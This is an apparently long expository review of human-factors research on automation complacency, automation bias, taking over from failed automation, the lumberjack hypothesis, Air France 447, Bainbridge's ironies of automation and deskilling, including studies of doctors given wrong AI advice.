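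An adequate test needs a standard for how often people should check and a record of how often they do. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation like the 1993 one, then compared it with data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time. The paper calls this inconsistent with complacency, which should make monitoring worse as people get used to the automation. But the standard depends on the modeller's assumptions. In that model, the best strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability, whereas under the formula above, people should check less often when failures are rarer.

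Manzey and colleagues measured people's checks directly. In their simulation, people oversee the life-support system of a space capsule while an automated aid diagnoses faults. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for 10 seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four particular readings to verify, so the researchers can count how many of the necessary checks a person made. This gives a clear standard for whether someone checked enough to be certain, but it doesn't settle whether certainty was worth the time, which was Moray and Inagaki's point.

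Accident investigators seldom have such a standard. According to Aerossurance, British rail investigators classified accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. Most of the cases had nothing to do with monitoring a machine, and a cause that broad gives a designer little to work on.

### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid didn't signal it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. If the aid is an alarm, omission errors come from misplaced reliance and commission errors from misplaced compliance.

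Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

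According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), people with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided group also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted them. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives enough detail to compare the whole session:

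| Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid caused new errors but reduced the total number. If people behaved the same way regardless of how often the aid failed, it would no longer reduce total errors once it failed on about 20% of events. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and shutting down a healthy engine is much worse than forgetting to report a position.

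On average, the students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, so they didn't make these errors out of a belief that it was infallible. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered these questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

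Professional pilots also make commission errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false message announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, even though they said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

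### Looking without taking in

Skitka and colleagues attributed these errors partly to people's tendency to save mental effort and partly to social habits. People make less effort on shared tasks and defer to authority, and they may treat a computer as a colleague or an expert. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave attention a larger role in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. On their account, complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people divide attention between automated and manual tasks.

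Complacency reinforces itself. An aid that has worked well gives its operator less reason to look at the underlying data, so the operator spends more time on other tasks. Usually nothing goes wrong and the other tasks benefit, so the operator checks even less. If the aid then misses a problem, the operator misses it too (an omission error), and if the aid gives bad advice, the operator follows it (a commission error). Noticing a failure interrupts this process, which fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that failures changed people's behaviour more than successes did.

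Earlier experiments with the space-capsule simulation support the account. Between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did hadn't made all the checks needed to verify it. Only a minority of the participants who had made all those checks followed the diagnosis.

Inadequate checking can't explain that minority's mistake, and Manzey and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Some people noticed that the readings contradicted the aid and decided to believe the aid, much as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* discounted his lookouts' reports. Others seem to have looked at the contrary readings without taking them in. Expectation can apparently fill gaps in memory too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" signs that they had expected but that had never appeared.

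The remedy depends on the explanation. Putting the readings next to the diagnosis would help people who don't bother to open them, but it might do little for people who look at them but see what the aid has led them to expect. Having operators write down what the readings show before they see the diagnosis might help more.

A more automated aid could make the bias stronger. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice. One identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right, but pilots did worse than with no aid when the aid was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Wrong advice hurt performance more when the aid also recommended actions. In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern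 in military command decisions.

Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students try three aids that automated successively more of the response to a fault. They expected more bias with more automation, but bias appeared to a similar extent with all three aids. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people with the most automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses. That aid acted automatically after a fixed time unless the operator vetoed it, so the time available differed between conditions. The evidence is too mixed to assume that an aid is safe just because it only offers a diagnosis.

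### Training, accountability and a second person

Letting people experience failures during training is one of the better-supported remedies. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people learned to use the space-capsule aid. Some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it could fail. Those who had seen failures later checked the diagnoses more thoroughly, although many still checked less than they needed to. The effect may fade, since each correct diagnosis after training gives people another reason to stop checking.

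Telling people about automation bias helps with one kind of error, following an aid's wrong instructions. In an experiment described in Skitka's report, 144 students performed the flight task, alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, another that they had to, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.8, 3.3 and 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, respectively, and only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference.

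None of this reduced omission errors, probably because people are reminded to check when the automation gives an instruction, but not when it gives none. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The best-trained group did still follow 43% of the automation's wrong instructions, but the review's conclusion understates the benefit, since this was about a third fewer than with ordinary training.

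Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. If each person missed 31% of unannounced events, the average in this experiment, and the two missed them independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second student had to do arithmetic problems as well as watch the display, as a real co-pilot has other duties, and both students could see the same prompts from the aid. To be an effective check, the second person would probably need to form a judgement before seeing the aid's.

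Accountability has produced less consistent results. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made airline pilots accountable in a similar way, perhaps because professional pilots are already accountable for their flying every day. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

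### Doctors who receive wrong AI advice

Medicine provides some of the most direct tests of automation bias in professionals, because researchers can insert errors into an AI system's advice without endangering a patient. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases. All had at least 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors with correct advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

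The errors affected only half the cases, so if performance on the others was unchanged, the difference on the affected cases was about 28 points. Some of that difference is help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from bad advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so it shows that 20 hours of training didn't eliminate the problem, but not whether training reduced it.

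In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, with and without advice from AI models. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example by diagnosing pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and 11.3 points lower with a biased model. When they were also shown which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned clinicians that the model was unreliable.

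Experience gives some protection against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

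The effect was much smaller in a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases, though the AI improved the experts' performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them more serious. Giving their own estimate first may have protected the experts, but their task differed too much from the radiologists' for the comparison to prove it.

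In other experiments, doctors made too little use of good advice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and on average became no more accurate with its help. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, barely higher than the 74% scored by those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

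A doctor can follow an AI when it is wrong, which is a commission error, or overrule it when it is right. A trial that counts only one of these mistakes can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. A doctor who always follows it gets those 90 right and makes commission errors on the other 10. A more sceptical doctor corrects 5 of the AI's 10 errors but also overrules 14 of its correct diagnoses, and so gets 81 right. The sceptical doctor shows half as much automation bias but misdiagnoses nine more patients.

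## Taking over when automation fails

Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task after the automation that was doing it stops working. A doctor who overrules an AI can still make the diagnosis from the patient's notes, but an air traffic controller whose conflict aid stops working may be in a worse position. If the aid has been detecting conflicts and transmitting turns all morning, then before choosing a turn the controller has to work out which aircraft it has already turned, which still need turning, and which pair will come too close first.

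### Being out of the loop

An operator who has lost track of a process because automation was running it is out of the loop. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, attribute the difficulty of taking over to a possible loss of skill and of situation awareness. Skill takes months or years to fade, so it can't explain trouble that appears an hour into a laboratory session. Awareness can fall much faster, and they propose three reasons:

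- People monitor less well. The controller looks at the screen less often because the aid seldom needs help.
- People process information passively. The controller watches the aid choose turns, and so understands and remembers less about them than if they had chosen the turns themselves.
- The feedback changes. If the aid sends turns straight to the cockpit, the controller no longer hears the pilots read them back.

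Endsley and Kiris tested these ideas with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation, took over some or all of the decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail. Lower situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept some control lost less awareness. With more automation, people still noticed the basic information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness. If they are right, reminding the controller to look at the screen would not help much.

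A later experiment complicated this because it suggested that which part of a task the computer does matters more than how much of it. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared many ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. People's awareness of the situation tended to rise with automation, and their performance after returning to manual control showed almost no overall trend. But they recovered worse from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions.

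### The lumberjack hypothesis

Wickens and his colleagues named their lumberjack hypothesis after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine performance and reduce workload. But when the automation fails, they expect performance to be worse than with less automation, because operators have lost situation awareness.

This doesn't mean that designers should always choose less automation. The choice depends on how often the automation fails:

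average value per use = benefit − failure probability × failure cost

Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff between two versions of the conflict aid. One only warns of conflicts, with a benefit of 5 per use and a harm of 100 when it fails. The other also transmits turns, with a benefit of 8 per use but a harm of 400 when it fails, because the controller is further out of the loop.

| Failure probability | Aid that warns | Aid that transmits turns |
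|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 2% | 3 | 0 |

The two aids break even at a failure probability of 1%. Below that, the more automated aid is better on average, even though the lumberjack hypothesis is true of it. Designers can raise the break-even point. If better training or a clearer display halved the loss from the second aid's failures to 200, that aid would remain the better choice up to 3%.

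The failure probability is often the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A team would need about 300 uses without a failure to be 95% confident that it is below 1%, and those uses would have to include the bad weather and heavy traffic in which the aid is most likely to fail.

### What the 2014 meta-analysis found

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported the size of their effects, so the team used rankings.

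The team ranked the versions of an aid in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them. Versions tied in performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The team then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 if every pair of versions is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is in the opposite order. With three versions, τ is 1 if people performed significantly better with each step up in automation, and 0.816 if they performed significantly better with the most automated version than with the other two, which tied. The team recorded 0 if no difference was significant.

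This method made very different experiments comparable, but it discarded a lot of information. In an experiment with only two versions, a significant difference produced a τ of 1 or −1, whether the difference was half a second or half a minute. A small experiment also counted as much as a large one.

The team averaged τ across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction. The last column of this table gives the result of the more usual two-sided test, recalculated from the published t values:

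| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Published p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 | 0.23 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the team's criterion for significance was lenient. The critical values in the published table are for a one-sided test at the 10% level. A one-sided test is defensible here because the hypothesis specifies a direction, but researchers more commonly use a 5% level. Only the improvement in routine performance is significant by the conventional two-sided 5% test.

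The p value published for the workload result, 0.056, is probably wrong. The individual results in the table do produce the published t value of −1.284, but with 12 experiments that corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.11. The published p is half of that, perhaps because someone halved it twice. The t value doesn't reach even the lenient critical value of −1.363, so the evidence that more automation lowers workload ratings is weaker than it appears.

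The result for situation awareness has a different problem, because the team used omission and commission errors as signs of low awareness, alongside direct tests such as SAGAT. Those errors are themselves failures to cope with faulty automation, so the result can't independently show that lost awareness explains poor performance after a failure.

The most practical finding concerned the step from automation that informs people to automation that selects actions for them. Across the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ for return-to-manual performance was −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that harm is most likely at this step, and advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over is a serious concern. But according to the table of individual results, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance,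 and the same three researchers ran both. The advice is sensible as a precaution, but two experiments are hardly enough to establish a general boundary.

### The dispute about expert operators

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Their objection is even stronger for return-to-manual performance, because only one of those four measured it. That experiment, with air traffic controllers, found no significant effect of automation. Onnasch and her colleagues had reported that expertise made no difference to the pattern, but they had almost no data that could have shown a difference.

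Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts grew over a series of simulator studies that began in 1997, which they listed in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) is the full report of their main counterexample, the nuclear study in which more automation improved situation awareness. Eight crews of licensed operators used a computerised system for guiding them through procedures, with four versions ranging from manual to highly automated. In each scenario, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close. More automation did not significantly worsen the crews' handling of the fault, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

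Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied with five objections:

1. The valve failed, but the procedure system didn't. Working automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
2. The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
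3. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, which Jamieson and Skraaning discounted.
4. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
5. The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether routine and failure performance trade off.

The first objection is the most serious, because the hypothesis is about what happens when people lose help they have come to depend on, and these crews still had it. The fourth is also strong. With eight crews, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is larger than the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. Crews also met a stuck valve in every scenario, so by the second scenario they may have been expecting trouble.

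The objection about awareness is fair, but it weakens the evidence on both sides because of how the meta-analysis measured awareness. Operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt are also relevant, although people who feel out of the loop don't necessarily perform worse.

None of this shows that the hypothesis holds for experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is still useful, because operators of a complex plant often have to deal with broken equipment while their automation is working. The result gives designers some evidence that more automated procedures needn't do harm in that situation.

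In the experiment with 48 people who had air traffic control experience, a display of the aircraft's altitudes greatly reduced the harm from the aid's first bad advice. But the experiment did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so it can't show whether the harm rises with the degree of automation either. Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment remains to be done.

### Newer experiments with students

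Recent experiments have supported parts of the hypothesis. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, an aid highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided which pairs would conflict. For the other half, another aid resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both aids failed on the same six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to handle unaided.

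Students with the more automated aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. That delay could matter in practice, because two aircraft flying straight at each other at 480 knots each would close more than 3 nautical miles in that time, and the minimum distance is 5. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, and workload was slightly but not significantly lower with more automation. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or routine conflict detection, so the experiment supports the prediction about failure but does not test the whole trade-off or its explanation.

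The students also answered questions about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement every three minutes. They were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more likely when their trust was above average. In an earlier experiment by the same group, higher trust made students slower and workload made no difference. The results differed even though both experiments used the same kind of aid, so it would be premature to build a system that predicts a bad takeover from an operator's answers to such questions.

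Even for students, a higher degree of automation doesn't reliably make taking over harder. In 2020 Tatasciore and colleagues had students track vessels in a simulated submarine control room, with automation that either analysed information or recommended decisions. The decision aid improved performance and reduced workload without additional harm to situation awareness or return-to-manual performance. The two kinds of automation fall on either side of the boundary where the meta-analysis found the most harm.

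### Air France 447 and the meaning of failure

The argument about the stuck valve is partly about what counts as an automation failure. The loss of Air France flight 447 shows why the term is hard to define.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and the automatic control of engine power disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which is when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Valid speed readings first returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half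 minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

*The limits of almost totally safe systems* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) discusses the accident as part of a wider worry that people are building systems too complex for their operators to understand. Wickens lists it among cases in which people could not cope with an automation failure. The accident fits the lumberjack hypothesis, since the automation had been flying well and the crew performed disastrously without it. But a single accident provides no comparison with a less automated aircraft, and crews of other Airbus aircraft had also lost their speed readings to ice but kept control.

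On a narrow definition, in which only a fault in the automation itself counts, nothing failed except the tubes. The autopilot disconnected as its designers intended. On a very broad definition, any misunderstanding between people and automation is an automation failure, which would put this accident in the same category as a driver who presses the wrong cruise control button. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that definitions at both extremes make it harder to explain how people respond. They propose three kinds of automation problem, plus a separate category for human and organisational mistakes. One way to sort the events of flight 447 is:

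| Category | Meaning | Possible example from flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation breaks | None |
| Systemic failure | Equipment, logic or functions interact badly | Blocked tubes cause the autopilot, engine control and stall protection to drop out together |
| Interaction breakdown | The design leaves people unable to work with the automation | The stall warning stopped at very low measured speeds and resumed when the pilot lowered the nose |
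| Human or organisational mistake | People misunderstand the automation or lack training | Pilots had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude |

The stall warning gave the crew misleading feedback even though each component followed its design. The computers ignored the angle of the airflow when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so lowering the nose, the correct response, brought the warning back. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys what automation is doing, including when it performs as designed. That focus would direct attention to the warning, but even with a better warning, the crew would still have had to fly the aircraft without the autopilot.

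van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, classify failures by how they come about. They distinguish basic failures of equipment, designs that don't suit the situation, poor coordination with people, and systemic failures in which several functions interfere with one another. In their example of a systemic failure, a Turkish Airlines aircraft stalled in 2009 because the autothrottle reduced power while the autopilot held the flight path. They treat a failed sensor as a basic failure, whereas Skraaning and Jamieson list it as systemic, so the blocked tubes of flight 447 belong to different categories in the two schemes.

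Chiou doubts that researchers need an agreed classification. Before calling automation's behaviour a failure, someone has to decide what it should have done, and the label can influence who gets the blame. Investigators look to the engineers when a case is labelled "automation failure" and to the operators when it is labelled "human performance challenges", while the organisation that knew of the problem may escape attention. She would let a case carry several labels, which suits flight 447 better than putting it in one row of the table. She still thinks such a list could help people decide what to test before a system goes into use.

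Van Paassen and colleagues point out that operators regard any loss of the automation's support as a failure, whatever caused it. This is a more useful criterion for experiments on taking over. By that standard, the pilots of flight 447 experienced an automation failure, even though the trouble started with a sensor and the autopilot behaved as designed. The nuclear crews didn't, because the procedure system kept working. The pilots' experience is therefore a better model for a test of the lumberjack hypothesis.

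Experiments rarely reproduce such events. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez applied Skraaning and Jamieson's categories to research on automated driving and found only two studies with a systemic failure. In most studies, the car unexpectedly changed what it was doing or asked the driver to take over. Nobody yet knows whether the kind of failure changes the effect of the degree of automation. An experiment that varied both would test the categories as well as the hypothesis.

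### Evidence that would decide the dispute

A fair test would give licensed operators different versions of the same aid, including one that informs them and one that selects and carries out actions. After working reliably for a long time, the aid itself would fail without warning. For some crews it would visibly stop, and for others it would give wrong advice or act on bad data. The researchers would measure routine performance before the failure and ask operators about the current state of the plant or traffic, as in SAGAT.

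A crew can experience a first failure only once, so each version would need different crews. If the effect in experts were as large as the delay Griffiths and colleagues found, researchers would need about 75 crews per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing two versions with crews of three would therefore take about 450 licensed operators.

No laboratory is likely to recruit that many, but operators already train in simulators. Instructors at many plants could add the same failure to a regular session and pool the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already draws on a database of training scenarios and on experiments with licensed operators. It also has a programme that tests both novices and operational staff on nuclear tasks. Giving both groups the same task could show whether expertise itself protects people. The current evidence can't show this because the student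 experiments differ from the nuclear one in both the people and the complexity of the work.

The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how large a difference matters. Suppose they agree that a delay of less than 6 seconds is harmless. If experts with the more automated aid were 1 second slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 seconds faster to 5 seconds slower, the hypothesis would have failed for a designer's practical purposes. If the interval ran from 10 seconds faster to 12 seconds slower, the difference would still be "not significant", but the researchers wouldn't know whether the aid causes a harmful delay.

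## Workload and loss of skill

An operator can lose track of a process within an hour of leaving it to a machine. Over months or years, the operator may also lose the skill to run it by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how these problems make each other worse. The paper, which deals mostly with industrial plants, became one of the best-known works in the field.

### Bainbridge's argument

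The argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The operator's job therefore becomes watching the automation and taking over when it can't cope.
3. People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen.
4. Skills fade without practice, and operators who only watch get no practice.
5. Automation usually needs help when something is wrong, so taking over requires more skill than ordinary work did.

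Operators therefore have to handle the hardest cases with the least practice. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge gives no data on what designers do, and her description doesn't fit every workplace. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) used a survey of German workers and found that much automation makes decisions and leaves people to carry them out. A warehouse worker who follows instructions from a headset, for example, has no hard cases to take over. Bainbridge's argument applies better to pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators.

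The claim that takeovers are harder than ordinary work rests mostly on logic. A machine that can handle ordinary situations will hand the unusual ones back to people, although it can also break down when nothing else is wrong. Experiments are needed to test whether people are poor monitors and whether unused skills fade.

### Underload, boredom and vigilance

Underload means a task demands too little to keep a person engaged. Boredom is a feeling that often accompanies it. The vigilance decrement is a measurable drop in how many signals a person catches as a watch goes on. These can occur separately. A controller with two aircraft on the screen at night is underloaded but may be enjoying a conversation, and a keen volunteer can miss more and more signals without feeling bored.

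Bainbridge's evidence on monitoring came from Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". This is too strong, since Mackworth's participants still caught most of the double steps.

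Experiments with automation partly support her. The 1996 study of a single failure found a similar decline with a simple system, but people in the 1993 complacency experiment who only monitored did very well. Their sessions were short and malfunctions were frequent, so monitoring was much easier than on a night shift in a control room.

Hinss and colleagues describe a study in which people became worse at deliberately directing their attention after 35 minutes on a task, but still noticed things that stood out. This supports Bainbridge's advice to use alarms for rare events, though someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings is a poor substitute for alarms, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

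The people in that study worked continuously, so they may have been tired rather than underloaded. A tired operator needs rest rather than the extra work that may help an underloaded one.

Watching can also be hard work. A 2008 review by Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews found that people rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high on the NASA-TLX, and higher still when the signals are harder to see. People also report feeling stressed afterwards, and blood flow in the brain declines along with their performance. Most of these tasks involved faint or brief signals on a dull display, so they were probably more tiring than watching a cockpit. Still, the findings suggest that managers shouldn't assume a job is easy because little happens on the screen.

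### Clumsy automation

In 1989 Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that reduces workload when it is already low and increases it when it is high. His main example was the flight management system. During cruise, it leaves pilots little to do. If a controller assigns a different runway shortly before landing, the pilots have to reprogram the system, check the new route and watch for other aircraft while descending.

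This pattern is common because automation carries out a plan, so it saves the most work while the plan holds. When the plan changes, someone has to give the machine the new plan, check that it was entered correctly and keep the process under control in the meantime.

Average workload can hide a rise in peak workload. Suppose a flight has 50 quiet minutes followed by 10 busy ones just before landing. Pilots flying by hand have a workload of 40 out of 100 in the quiet period and 70 in the busy one, for an average of 45. If automation changes these figures to 15 and 95, the average drops to about 28, but the pilots are close to their limit in the busy period. A single NASA-TLX rating after the flight might record only the lower average.

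Wiener relied largely on questionnaires and interviews, which show when pilots felt busy but not how much spare capacity they had. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment by Ephrath that measured performance. A computer aid made the system perform worse, because operators still made their own decisions and also had to check the computer's. Designers can reduce such extra work by making changes of plan quick to enter, or by letting pilots switch to a simpler mode in which they just select a heading.

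### How well pilots keep their skills

Bainbridge expected physical skills to deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of when and how far to move a control. An operator who is out of practice might overcorrect and make the process oscillate, as a heavy-handed pilot does with an aircraft. She expected knowledge to fade too, because people most easily recall what they use often.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested the manual and thinking skills of sixteen airline pilots, who flew routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to Werfelman (2015), their instrument scanning and manual control remained strong, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without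 a map display. The pilots also reported their thoughts during the flights. The aviation publication AIN (2014) reports that those who relied more on the computers and let their minds wander were more likely to have rusty thinking skills.

Earlier research offers an explanation. As Casner and colleagues summarise it, occasional practice is enough to keep a well-learned hand-eye skill, but thinking skills need more frequent practice however well they were learned. Airline pilots may also have practised their thinking skills less, because they still fly by hand for part of many flights but seldom have to navigate without a map display.

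The study tested a few pilots once and had no earlier scores to compare with theirs, so it can't prove that automation caused the weaknesses. Pilots whose minds wandered might have had weaker thinking skills to begin with.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, was less reassuring about hand-flying. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots as they flew an instrument approach by hand. Their accuracy differed significantly between four groups with different amounts of practice: captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul fleets. The groups also differ in other ways, including age, so practice may not explain the whole difference. The two studies are compatible, because a study of 126 pilots can detect a loss of precision that a study of 16 would miss, and a pilot who has lost some precision may still fly acceptably.

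Pilots often think they have lost skill. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a 1998 Australian report in which 43% of the pilots surveyed said their manual flying had declined since they started flying advanced aircraft. Self-reports are weaker evidence than simulator tests, but these suggest that many pilots would welcome more practice.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence about AI and professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done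 without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

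The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

But the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have examined each patient more quickly, and the study had no data on how long examinations took. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

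The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In earlier trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. In this study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. Something besides skill may have been lowering detection in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it.

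*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises published objections to the study. One is that if doctors had lost skill, they should have found significantly fewer adenomas per examination and fewer advanced adenomas, but neither number fell significantly. This objection is only partly convincing. Adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, but the estimate was less precise. Advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a less careful doctor might still find them.

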